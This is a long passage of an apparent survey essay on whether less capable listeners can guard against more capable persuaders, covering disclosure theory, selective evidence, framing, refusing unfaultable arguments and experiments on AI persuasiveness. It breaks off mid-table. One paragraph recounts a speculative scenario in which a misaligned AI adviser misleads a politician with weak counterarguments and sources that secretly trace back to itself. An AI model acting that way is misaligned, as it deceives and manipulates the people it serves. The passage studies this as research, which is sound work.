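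A weak checker can protect itself by assuming the worst, which takes very little reasoning power, but only under certain conditions. A speaker who knows far more than the listener can make each of those conditions fail.

First, the listener must know what the speaker could have shown her. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, but half the sellers have never counted theirs and can't prove that they haven't. A seller who counted five can stay silent and be mistaken for one who never counted. If buyers and sellers both reason correctly, buyers will value a silent seller's box at about 41 apples, and every seller who counted fewer will stay silent. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

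The problem is worse when the listener doesn't know there is anything to disclose. Li, Peitz and Zhao study a firm whose product contains an ingredient that may be harmful, and some of its customers have never heard of the risk. Those customers can't be suspicious when the firm fails to mention it. The tenant can ask a chatbot about rent increases because she knows that leases contain them, but if she has never heard of an indemnity clause, she won't notice when the chatbot doesn't mention one.

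Second, the listener must be able to verify what the speaker discloses. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers. To explain that contribution to a patient, the doctor might have to teach her four years of medicine. He could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody can verify that. A patient who followed the checking strategy would have to reject both the explanation and the claim, even if they were true and would have helped her choose.

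Sometimes the speaker can offer a guarantee instead. A buyer can't judge how well a car is built, but she can tell when it breaks down, so a full warranty can replace an explanation. Grossman argues that if the seller offers less than a full warranty, she should suspect that he is hiding poor quality. A guarantee helps only if the buyer would notice the failure and could make the seller pay for it, and someone who gets bad advice about a lease from a chatbot might never find out.

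Third, the listener must know the speaker's motives to know what the worst is. Every apple seller wants the buyer to believe that the box is full. But if a financial adviser leaves a fund off his list, a client who doesn't know who pays him can't tell whether he left it off because it is bad or because it competes with his employer's. If the client assumes the fund is bad, he is right in the first case, but in the second he believes what the adviser wants him to believe.

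### More facts than a listener can take in

Even when all three conditions hold, the listener may not have time to hear everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts, fewer than the salesman has. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't deceived, because she assumes that no fact he left out is more favourable than the worst one he mentioned, but she may learn very little.

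The coin example shows how little a listener may learn from true facts that a speaker has selected. The friend has time to hear about only 20 tosses, and the speaker reports 20 heads. If he saw 25 tosses, his report is strong evidence that the coin favours heads, because a coin that favours tails would be unlikely to produce so many. If he saw 100, he could have found 20 heads with either coin. The more tosses he has to choose from, the less she learns from the 20 he reports, even though he reports each one truthfully. A persuader with access to much of what people have written about a subject has a very large stock of facts to choose from. A later section describes experiments on how much a stream of facts sways people.

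A listener who reasons imperfectly can do much worse than learn nothing. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin study a listener who treats related sources as independent, a mistake people have made in several experiments. In the following version of their example, the listener receives reports on whether a company will fail, which she initially thinks is as likely as not. The sender wants her to be at least two-thirds confident of the wrong answer.

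A persuader who gives his listener a single report that is right two times in three can fool her one time in three. With three such reports, he can arrange for all of them to be right half the time and for exactly two to be wrong the other half. Each report is still right two times in three, as she believes. But when two are wrong, she lets one of them cancel the correct one and trusts the other, and ends up two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. He therefore fools her half the time. With ten less accurate reports he can fool her two times in three, and with enough reports almost every time.

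The only information she lacks is how the sender linked the three reports. If she knew that, she would never be wrong, because she would know from a two-to-one split that the majority was lying.

Levy and colleagues describe their result as a worst case, since the listener notices no connection between the reports and the sender can send as many as he likes. Other errors do less damage. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study people who start from different beliefs, and Levy and colleagues note that a sender can't fully manipulate a listener whose only mistake is a wrong starting belief. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), a listener who misjudges evidence to a fixed degree does no worse on average than if she had heard nothing. The sender's knowledge of her bias hurts her in some cases but not in others. *Sequential Non-Bayesian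 Persuasion* (2025) finds that a sender can use the order of his evidence to influence some listeners who misread even a single piece of it.

*Causal Persuasion* (2026) describes "persuasion by nitpicking", a tactic that uses the listener's real mistakes against her. Suppose a factory's smoke is a cause of a resident's cough, and the factory's spokesman wants her to believe the two are unrelated. He can't persuade her if she is sophisticated, because he can never prove that something else explains the whole connection. But if she is naive, he may be able to point out a genuine error elsewhere in her account of the illness, then offer a new account that fits what she has seen and leaves out the smoke. Because his criticism is correct, checking it would only make her trust him more.

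### Framing and the choice of question

A speaker can also change someone's decision without withholding anything. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When they described the first option as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same option, only 22 percent chose it. Subtracting either number from 600 gives the other, so a checker would find nothing wrong with either description.

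Speakers often have the most influence before the argument starts, when they decide what it will be about. Alonso and Câmara give the example of a pharmaceutical company that chooses which animal tests to perform first. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies, which can commission outside research on smoking and limit how precise it is. The researchers might still report every result honestly. Similarly, a landlord's chatbot could spend an hour explaining, accurately and with citations, why the deposit clause is fair. If the tenant has only an hour, she will check that clause carefully and never reach the one about rent.

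Whoever sets the order of a group's votes can sometimes decide the outcome. Suppose three directors are choosing a city for a new office. One prefers Leeds, then York, then Hull. Another prefers York, then Hull, then Leeds, and the last prefers Hull, then Leeds, then York. Two of the three prefer Leeds to York, two prefer York to Hull, and two prefer Hull to Leeds. If the chair wants Hull, she can hold a vote between Leeds and York first, which Leeds wins, and then put Leeds against Hull. She could get either of the other cities by starting with a different pair. The directors vote honestly, and nobody tells them anything false.

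The natural defence is to ask what is missing. Yudkowsky points out that courts rely on this, since each piece of evidence helps one side or the other, so someone has a motive to present it. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but real problems often have many sides. The second arguer must also have access to what the first left out. An opponent in a debate can answer the chatbot's hour on deposits by pointing to the rent clause because both of them can read the lease, but he can't point to a study that the tobacco company decided not to fund.

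Asking the persuader for the other side is riskier. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a speculative post from 2026, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser wants him to distrust a longtime aide. When he asks for the evidence against its claim, the AI shows him the weakest counterarguments. Six other sources seem to support the claim, but they all trace back to the same AI. Levy and colleagues study the mistake of treating such sources as independent. Some of the evidence in the story is fake, but the post suggests that such persuasion will often need no explicit lies, only emphasis on some facts and neglect of others. It acknowledges that it doesn't argue strongly for this.

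A listener could respond by ignoring everything a partisan tells her. Yudkowsky warns against this, because it would let her dismiss any fact she dislikes. If she already knows the best arguments for her own side, she has little reason to suspect that an opponent is hiding others, so she should take the facts he presents at face value. The warning applies less if she is new to the subject and is hearing about it from only one side. The next section covers whether she may then reject the argument outright.

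### Information or reasoning power?

Here, the stronger party's extra information does more harm than its greater cleverness. Suppose the coin in the opening example had come up heads 30 times and tails 70 times. The speaker could still have reported twenty heads. If his friend were as clever as he is but knew only what he told her, she would realise that his report meant little and keep her estimate at 50 percent. If she were no cleverer than before but could watch the whole video, she could count the tails and see that the coin almost certainly favours tails.

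The prosecutor has an even smaller advantage. He reasons no better than the judge, and when he designs his investigation he knows no more than she does about who is guilty. He gets twice as many convictions as he would if the judge knew who was guilty, only because he decides what both of them can find out. Being cleverer would not help the judge with the same evidence, but being able to order one more test might.

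Reasoning power matters more for whether the listener ends up ignorant or deceived. A listener who knows how a speaker selects his evidence, and reasons correctly about it, may learn nothing from him, but he can't systematically lead her to false beliefs. If she overlooks the selection, or a connection between her sources, she can end up confidently wrong. A more capable persuader can make this more likely by selecting evidence that looks like a random sample, or by arranging sources whose connection she won't notice.

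## Is it reasonable to reject an argument one cannot fault?

A listener who finds no false step in an argument, and can't tell how the speaker chose his facts, can still refuse to change her mind. Refusing takes almost no ability, so she can do so even when questioning and debate have failed or were never possible. But it looks unreasonable, because she is rejecting a conclusion without being able to say what is wrong with the argument for it.

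### Learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends rejecting arguments one cannot fault. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and the replies to them made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several rounds. He escaped by reading other crackpots, some of them almost as gifted as Velikovsky, whose theories could not all be true, since Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

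If five incompatible theories each convince a reader, at least four are false. Alexander could therefore tell that he was a poor judge of arguments about ancient history without learning more about the subject. He decided to believe what archaeology professors believe, however good an argument against them sounds.

Alexander applies this policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks that people with less education need it more widely, since a politician or a swindler could otherwise argue them into anything, and that they protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird. How well this works depends on what the people around them believe, and he notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

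### How much a convincing argument should count

Alexander's justification is that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence either way. Suppose a listener hears arguments for 1,000 surprising claims, of which ten are true, so she starts out giving each a 1 percent chance. She is convinced by the arguments for 90 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, which makes nine true claims and 99 false ones. A claim whose argument convinces her therefore has a nine in 108 chance of being true, or about 8.3 percent.

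The better an arguer is at defending false claims, the less his arguments should change her belief. If a more able arguer can make false claims convincing 85 percent of the time, she will find nine true claims and about 842 false ones convincing, so a convincing argument raises her belief only to about 1.1 percent.

A convincing argument should count for more if the listener has reason to think the adviser is honest. An honest adviser who knows which claims are true argues only for those, while a dishonest one uses the skill just described to argue for anything. If she is 90 percent sure he is honest, a convincing argument from him should raise her confidence in a claim from 1 percent to about 10 percent. If she is 99 percent sure, it should raise it to about 52 percent. The argument is the same in both cases, and nearly all the difference comes from what she knew about him beforehand.

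The calculation doesn't support everything in Alexander's essay. He says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right, but someone who keeps a prior belief of 1 percent still admits one chance in a hundred. The calculation also covers only the experience of being convinced, which a false argument can produce. Passing a test that false claims rarely pass is stronger evidence. In the small sum-check example, a false sum survives one round of questioning at most about 2 percent of the time, however capable the prover is. Passing once would raise a 1 percent belief to at least 33 percent, and passing three times would raise it above 99.9 percent.

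### Knowing that an argument misleads

Alexander refuses because he doesn't trust his own judgement of the subject. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends refusal by people who know that the conclusion is false. A familiar trick proof starts with a and b both equal to 1. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². This factorises as (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b, so 2 = 1, and therefore 1 = 0. The cancellation is invalid because a − b is zero. Someone who has forgotten that you can't divide by zero may find every step compelling, but she still knows that 1 isn't 0.

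Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" to someone who has spent significant time on it, finds each step compelling and can't expose a flaw. In his terms, she is open-minded towards the argument only if she is then willing to lose some confidence in her own view. He thinks everyone should accept closed-mindedness towards arguments that 1 = 0, and he extends it to disputes in ethics, politics, religion and science. He argues that people often have strong support for their views on these subjects, while their failure to find a flaw is rather weak evidence against those views.

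Failing to find a flaw in an argument is weakest as evidence for it when the failure is unsurprising. A person who doesn't understand Bayesian statistics should expect to miss the flaws in bad statistical arguments, so finding no flaw in one gives her little reason to accept it. She can still know that its conclusion is false if her knowledge rests on something she can judge. Fantl applies this to meta-analyses that seem to demonstrate psychic powers. Someone may know that there are no such powers without being able to say where the statistics went wrong. Fantl also says honest arguers should present the opposing case fully, because doing so trains their readers to judge the argument. A trained reader who still finds no flaw has less excuse for dismissing the argument.

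Fantl concludes from this that someone who knows an argument is misleading shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, because that would mean being willing to move towards a conclusion she knows to be false. Often she shouldn't engage closed-mindedly either, since pretending to be open to persuasion can be insincere or disrespectful. He rejects three proposed grounds for a general duty to engage: that the practice of argument requires it, that society learns more when people hear each other out, and that the person arguing has a right to a hearing.

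If Fantl is right, a very capable persuader should be easy to resist in principle, because nobody would be surprised to miss a flaw in its arguments. But his defence protects only knowledge that the listener already has. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether her lease lets the landlord raise the rent doesn't know the answer. If she refuses to believe what the chatbot tells her, she still doesn't know, and she still has to decide what to do.

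### Dogmatists, surprises and convenient doubts

The obvious objection to rejecting arguments one cannot fault is that it permits dogmatism. In 1973 Gilbert Harman published a puzzle that he credited to Saul Kripke. If someone knows that a claim is true, she can infer that any evidence against it is misleading, so she can apparently resolve to ignore all such evidence. Harman answered that new evidence can make her lose that knowledge. Fantl agrees that some apparently flawless arguments do this, so he needs to explain when someone keeps her knowledge despite such an argument.

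That account doesn't help people who are wrong about what they know. A follower of Velikovsky who feels certain of Velikovsky's chronology will think Fantl's rule permits him to ignore the archaeologists. It doesn't, because he lacks knowledge, but he can't tell that from how certain he feels. Fantl opens his book with a passage from Bertrand Russell, who grants that open-mindedness has limits in theory but says he would almost always recommend it in practice, because people have too little of it.

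People who refuse arguments they cannot fault also miss surprising truths. In the example above, a listener who rejects all 1,000 claims avoids hundreds of falsehoods but misses all ten truths, and one of those might matter more than everything else she believes. Alexander concedes that only people who don't share his helplessness can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives some idea of the harm that missing such truths can do. The belief that Jews murdered Christians for their blood persisted for centuries, and belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions. People who held these beliefs could keep them by refusing even good arguments against them.

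A law student who commented under Alexander's essay offered a case on the other side. He had researched the history of eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, whom the student considered wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, and the student admitted that Butler may just have been lucky. A stubborn person will sometimes be right when everyone cleverer is wrong, but nobody can tell from his stubbornness when that is the case.

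Refusing to accept arguments one cannot fault does the most harm when people do it selectively. Suppose a listener starts out 50 percent sure of a claim and hears two arguments on each side, all equally convincing. If she counts each as nine-to-one evidence, they cancel and she stays at 50 percent. But if she dismisses the two unwelcome ones as the work of clever arguers, she ends up almost 99 percent sure, just as if a partisan had chosen which arguments she heard. To avoid this, she has to discount welcome arguments from the same source just as heavily.

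In *Resistance to Evidence*, the philosopher Mona Simion argues that people have a duty to update on evidence that is available and undefeated, and that someone who resists easily available evidence is malfunctioning as a thinker. Because this duty covers only undefeated evidence, it leaves room for the weaker party to reject an argument she cannot fault if she has a reason to discount it.

### When persuasion stops being a sign of truth

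Philosophers distinguish two kinds of defeater, or reason to give up a belief. Suppose a shopper thinks a jumper is red because it looks red. If the manufacturer tells her that it made the jumper only in white, she has a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that her belief is false. If she notices a red lamp above the shelf, she has an undercutting defeater. The jumper may still be red, but its appearance no longer gives her a good reason to think so.

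In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), Ari Deller argues that persuasive AI will provide an undercutting defeater for beliefs formed through argument, meaning a reason to doubt that the arguments support those beliefs. Robin McKenna's commentary, *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (2026), sets out the steps of Deller's argument.

1. Developers can train models to persuade, because people can tell when something has persuaded them. They often can't train models to be truthful in the same way, because they don't know enough to judge the answers.
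2. Models will therefore become very good at producing persuasive arguments for any conclusion, true or false.
3. Many of the persuasive arguments in circulation will then have false conclusions or give poor reasons for true ones.
4. So finding an argument persuasive will no longer be a good sign that it is a good argument.

Deller compares this to a test that jewellers used to identify diamonds by their unusually high heat conduction. The test worked until the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, which also passes it. After that, a jeweller who relied on the test didn't know that he was holding a diamond even when he was. Similarly, someone persuaded of a truth by an AI-generated argument would not know that it was true. Deller's conclusion requires that a large share of persuasive arguments really are bad, because the mere possibility of being misled has always existed.

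The first step has some support. According to an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, the techniques that made models most persuasive in recent experiments also made them less accurate.

McKenna accepts the conclusion but thinks the problem is the number of arguments. Models are already about as persuasive as people, and they can produce arguments for every side of every question with almost no effort. Nobody could examine more than a few of these arguments properly, and many of their conclusions must be false because they conflict. On this view, the danger doesn't depend on AI becoming far more persuasive than people. McKenna adds that intellectuals also argue persuasively for incompatible conclusions, and that people can still learn from them only because good arguments take humans a long time to write.

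However, quantity alone doesn't make persuasiveness a worse sign of truth. If half of all persuasive arguments are bad today, and models produce a thousand times as many, and half of those are bad too, a random persuasive argument is just as likely to be good as before. Moissanite made the diamond test unreliable by changing the proportion of fakes. McKenna argues more convincingly that when people can check only a tiny fraction of the arguments they meet, more of the bad ones will go unchallenged.

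Deller's conclusion also has two limits. An undercutting defeater removes a reason without supplying one for the opposite view, so a listener should return to her earlier belief, which may be well supported. The defeater also affects only beliefs that rest on being persuaded. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8051 has a reason for her answer that no amount of persuasive writing can undercut.

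### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

If some sources produce more bad arguments than others, a listener can learn something about an argument's quality from its origin. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), calls this evidence about evidence. He says that a text by a human expert deserves more attention than one by a language model, even if the words are identical, because the expert's authorship is a sign that the view is worth thinking about. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time and often can't follow the details outside their own field.

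The calculation with 1,000 claims supports him on identical texts, since the same convincing argument should raise a listener's belief to 8.3 percent if it came from the first arguer and to 1.1 percent if it came from the second. Schwitzgebel discounts models' arguments because he thinks experts reason better, while Deller discounts them because models may become too persuasive. If models come to reason better than experts, Schwitzgebel's reason will no longer apply, but Deller's may become stronger.

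Philosophers who replied to the Daily Nous post disagreed about how much an argument's origin matters. Patrick Lin defended skipping AI-assisted work as a way to cope with too much reading, since models can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. Dale Miller thought that once a leading journal has published a paper, it hardly matters whether a person wrote it. Another commenter replied that papers vary greatly even in the best journals, and that the author has usually thought hardest about the topic. Eli Alshanetsky pointed out that there is no public method for verifying that a person wrote something. This is a serious problem for a listener facing a deceiver, because the deceiver can put a trusted person's name on the argument.

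Matthew Braham asked whether readers should ignore a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, because an AI had produced it. He later reported that a mathematician had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and that other mathematicians had begun checking it. Lin replied that most philosophical claims can't be checked this way. The two examples suggest that the more easily a listener can test a claim herself, the less she needs to know about who made it.

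### What total refusal costs

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI told only to provide relevant facts and counterarguments reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points. When the researchers warned people that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by about nine points. If those people had refused to listen, they would have kept their false beliefs. But models can also increase belief in conspiracy theories, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

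Whether refusal is worth the loss of good advice depends on how likely the adviser is to be honest and how much damage a dishonest one could do. Suppose a listener answers 60 percent of questions of some kind correctly on her own. An honest adviser would be right 95 percent of the time, and a dishonest one would always mislead her. If all mistakes are equally bad, she should follow the adviser if it is more than about 63 percent likely to be honest. But a dishonest adviser can save its lies for the questions where they do the most harm. If each lie does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, she should follow the adviser only if she is more than 96 percent sure it is honest.

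Few people treat advisers in this all-or-nothing way. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* expects AI systems to be treated like technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats their own field studies. Politicians listen to these advisers without fully trusting them. The commenter has low confidence in this prediction and makes an exception for AI that is superhuman at persuasion or decision-making.

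### Refusing some of the time

One middle policy is to accept surprising claims only when they come with an independent test. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A layperson can't follow the calculations, but she can look at the sky on the day. The tenant can ask the chatbot which clause its answer depends on, and read it. The policy doesn't help with moral and philosophical claims, or with predictions about the distant future, because no such test is available in time.

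Another policy is to require more confidence for drastic actions than for beliefs. Suppose the chatbot argues that the tenant may lawfully stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. If she withholds the rent, she will gain £500 if the argument is right and lose her home, which she values at £9,500, if it is wrong. She should therefore withhold the rent only if she is more than 95 percent sure. Phoning a housing charity takes only half an hour, so even a 10 percent chance that the chatbot is right may be enough to justify the call.

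This rule fails if the persuader can set the stakes. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning, and has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. A listener can protect herself by ignoring any stakes for which she has only the persuader's word.

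Delay gives other people time to find the flaw. Alexander praises doctors for ignoring exciting new studies until many others have confirmed them. Suppose critics have a 20 percent chance each month of exposing a false argument and never wrongly discredit a true one. After a year, only 7 percent of false arguments will remain unexposed. If critics have not discredited the able arguer's argument by then, the listener's belief in it should rise from 1.1 percent to about 13 percent. But if critics have so many arguments to read that their monthly chance falls to 1 percent, waiting a year will barely change her belief. McKenna's worry about quantity therefore also applies to delay.

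The remaining policy is to judge the arguer by his record. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with them
- what people who are qualified to assess experts say about them, including through credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

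He thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford expects track records to limit the damage from AI, because people will trust models less if made-up facts make them unreliable.

An adviser's good record is better evidence that he rarely makes honest mistakes than that he won't deceive. If he answers 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, he probably lies about fewer than 3 percent of such questions, since someone who lied about that many would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. But a deceiver can answer every question truthfully until he gets one worth lying about. His record protects the listener only if he can't tell which answers she will check and the questions she checks include some he would want to lie about.

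Goldman warns that counting the experts who agree helps only if they formed their views independently. If the housing charity's adviser puts the tenant's question to the same chatbot the tenant used and passes on the answer, the tenant still has only one opinion to go on. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna worries that persuasive AI will let a few powerful actors dominate the arguments people use to discuss important issues.

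## How well do people resist more capable persuaders in experiments?

In theory, a listener can protect herself fairly well by discounting partisan arguments, waiting for critics and checking an adviser's record. Only experiments can show whether people do these things. Older research on how people judge one another's arguments gives some reason for optimism, but recent experiments with chatbots give less.

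### How people guard against being misled

People depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim in *Epistemic vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms that keep communication worthwhile despite this risk. Sperber and colleagues consider lies the bigger problem because speakers' interests rarely match the listener's exactly, and speakers sometimes benefit from misleading her.

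Vigilance may also deter dishonesty. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners might catch them out. If so, people may be less safe with a speaker who loses nothing by being caught, such as a chatbot they talk to once in a study.

Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), explains why people tend to judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. When people argue for something, they look for reasons on their own side and settle for weak ones, because waiting for an objection is less work than anticipating every possible one. When someone argues against their view, they demand good reasons but will usually accept them when they hear them.

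In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people who work alone say the ball costs ten cents, and find reasons to stick with that answer. The right answer is five cents, and a group member who knows it nearly always convinces the others. People who feel sure of the wrong answer are as likely to change their minds as people who have doubts. Mercier also cites experiments in which people discounted an authority who had no expertise or had a conflict of interest.

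These findings support the optimist, but the puzzle is a favourable case. A listener can confirm the right answer in seconds by adding $0.05 and $1.05, and can rule out a wrong answer the same way. Group discussion also improved medical diagnoses and economic forecasts, which are harder to check. However, Mercier notes that discussion works only if the participants share some incentive, such as a wish to have accurate beliefs, and a deceiver doesn't share that incentive.

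### Signals that cost a chatbot nothing

Maynard (2026) suggests in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that chatbots may get past epistemic vigilance even when nobody intends to deceive. A person who explains a difficult subject fluently has usually had to learn it, and a person who helps patiently has given up some time. Listeners can therefore treat fluency and helpfulness as evidence of competence and good intentions. A chatbot can be fluent and helpful with almost no effort, whether or not it is right.

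Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals". The chatbot really is fluent and helpful, but these traits reveal much less about it than they would about a person. It also has no visible motive, whereas a salesman's commission makes buyers wary. On Maynard's account, people stay vigilant by looking for reasons to doubt, so they tend to believe a speaker who gives them none.

Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, as Maynard acknowledges. He supports it partly by citing Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as showing that AI messages change attitudes more than human-written ones. But that study had no human persuaders. It compared chatbots with one another, with fixed AI-written messages, and with a control group that nobody tried to persuade.

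Maynard expects the effect to be weaker when people know the subject, compare several sources, face a serious decision or have been warned about the AI. A warning may not help much, though, since the AI in the *Just the Facts* experiment kept most of its effect on people who had been warned.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

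In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, then rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

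The human persuaders included 132 randomly chosen online workers and 87 of the best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies for debate and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Of these debaters, 43 returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The other 19 persuaders were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All the groups except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

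| Human persuaders | Average shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last two rows make coaching look less useful than it may have been, because they compare the debaters with AI results from different sets of experiments. When the researchers compared debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. The debaters improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

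No individual matched the AI either. Among 318 estimates of individuals' persuasiveness, which count coached debaters twice, the highest was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the same experiments. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to members of the human groups.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence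 is much too large to be due to chance.

### More claims than a listener can check

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words and waited 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

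The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a statistically significant lead over people. Participants also rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. The gap in their ratings of how well it understood them was only about half as large.

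At a human pace, then, the AI was no more persuasive than a trained debater. It won by making claims much faster than anyone could check them, and there is no sign that it found arguments too clever for people to think of. A listener who spent two minutes looking up each of 37 claims would need 74 minutes. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the software ended them if either side was inactive for four minutes, so participants had no time to check more than a few claims.

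The advantage in speed therefore mattered more here than any advantage in reasoning. It is also easier for the weaker party to remove, since she can insist on short messages and check each one before going on.

But the researchers limited length and speed together, so they can't say which mattered more. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. According to the researchers' figures, coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slower AI, which made 12.

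Hackenburg and colleagues also don't know why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little support, or a listener might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A persuader who makes many claims is also more likely to include one that a particular listener finds convincing. This last explanation resembles the pessimist's search for an argument that the checker will accept, except that the persuader tries the arguments directly on the checker.

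### Which techniques persuade, and how accurate they are

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which *Science* later published, had already linked persuasion to the number of claims a model makes. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to use techniques such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

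Tailoring the message to the listener mattered much less. When the researchers gave models information about a participant's views, and in some cases their age, gender and politics, persuasion rose by less than half a point on average. No method of tailoring added more than one point.

The study also tried a simple version of the pessimist's search. The researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for freely available models and about 0.6 points for commercial ones, which is far from letting a model convince anyone of anything. With the search, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

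More persuasive models were also less accurate. Automated fact-checking, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all the models' claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The March version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

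The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They suspect that models which try to produce as many facts as possible run short of true ones.

However, listeners didn't filter out the falsehoods either. In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This counts against the idea that vigilance deters lying, because a persuader who invents facts to fill a gap loses almost nothing by it.

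### Arguing for false conclusions

Most political proposals are neither true nor false, so experiments on them can't show whether people resist falsehoods better than truths. Conspiracy theories provide a clearer test. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, the current version of the study mentioned earlier. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. An automated check rated 91 percent of the theories false.

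The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale and what share of the model's checked claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
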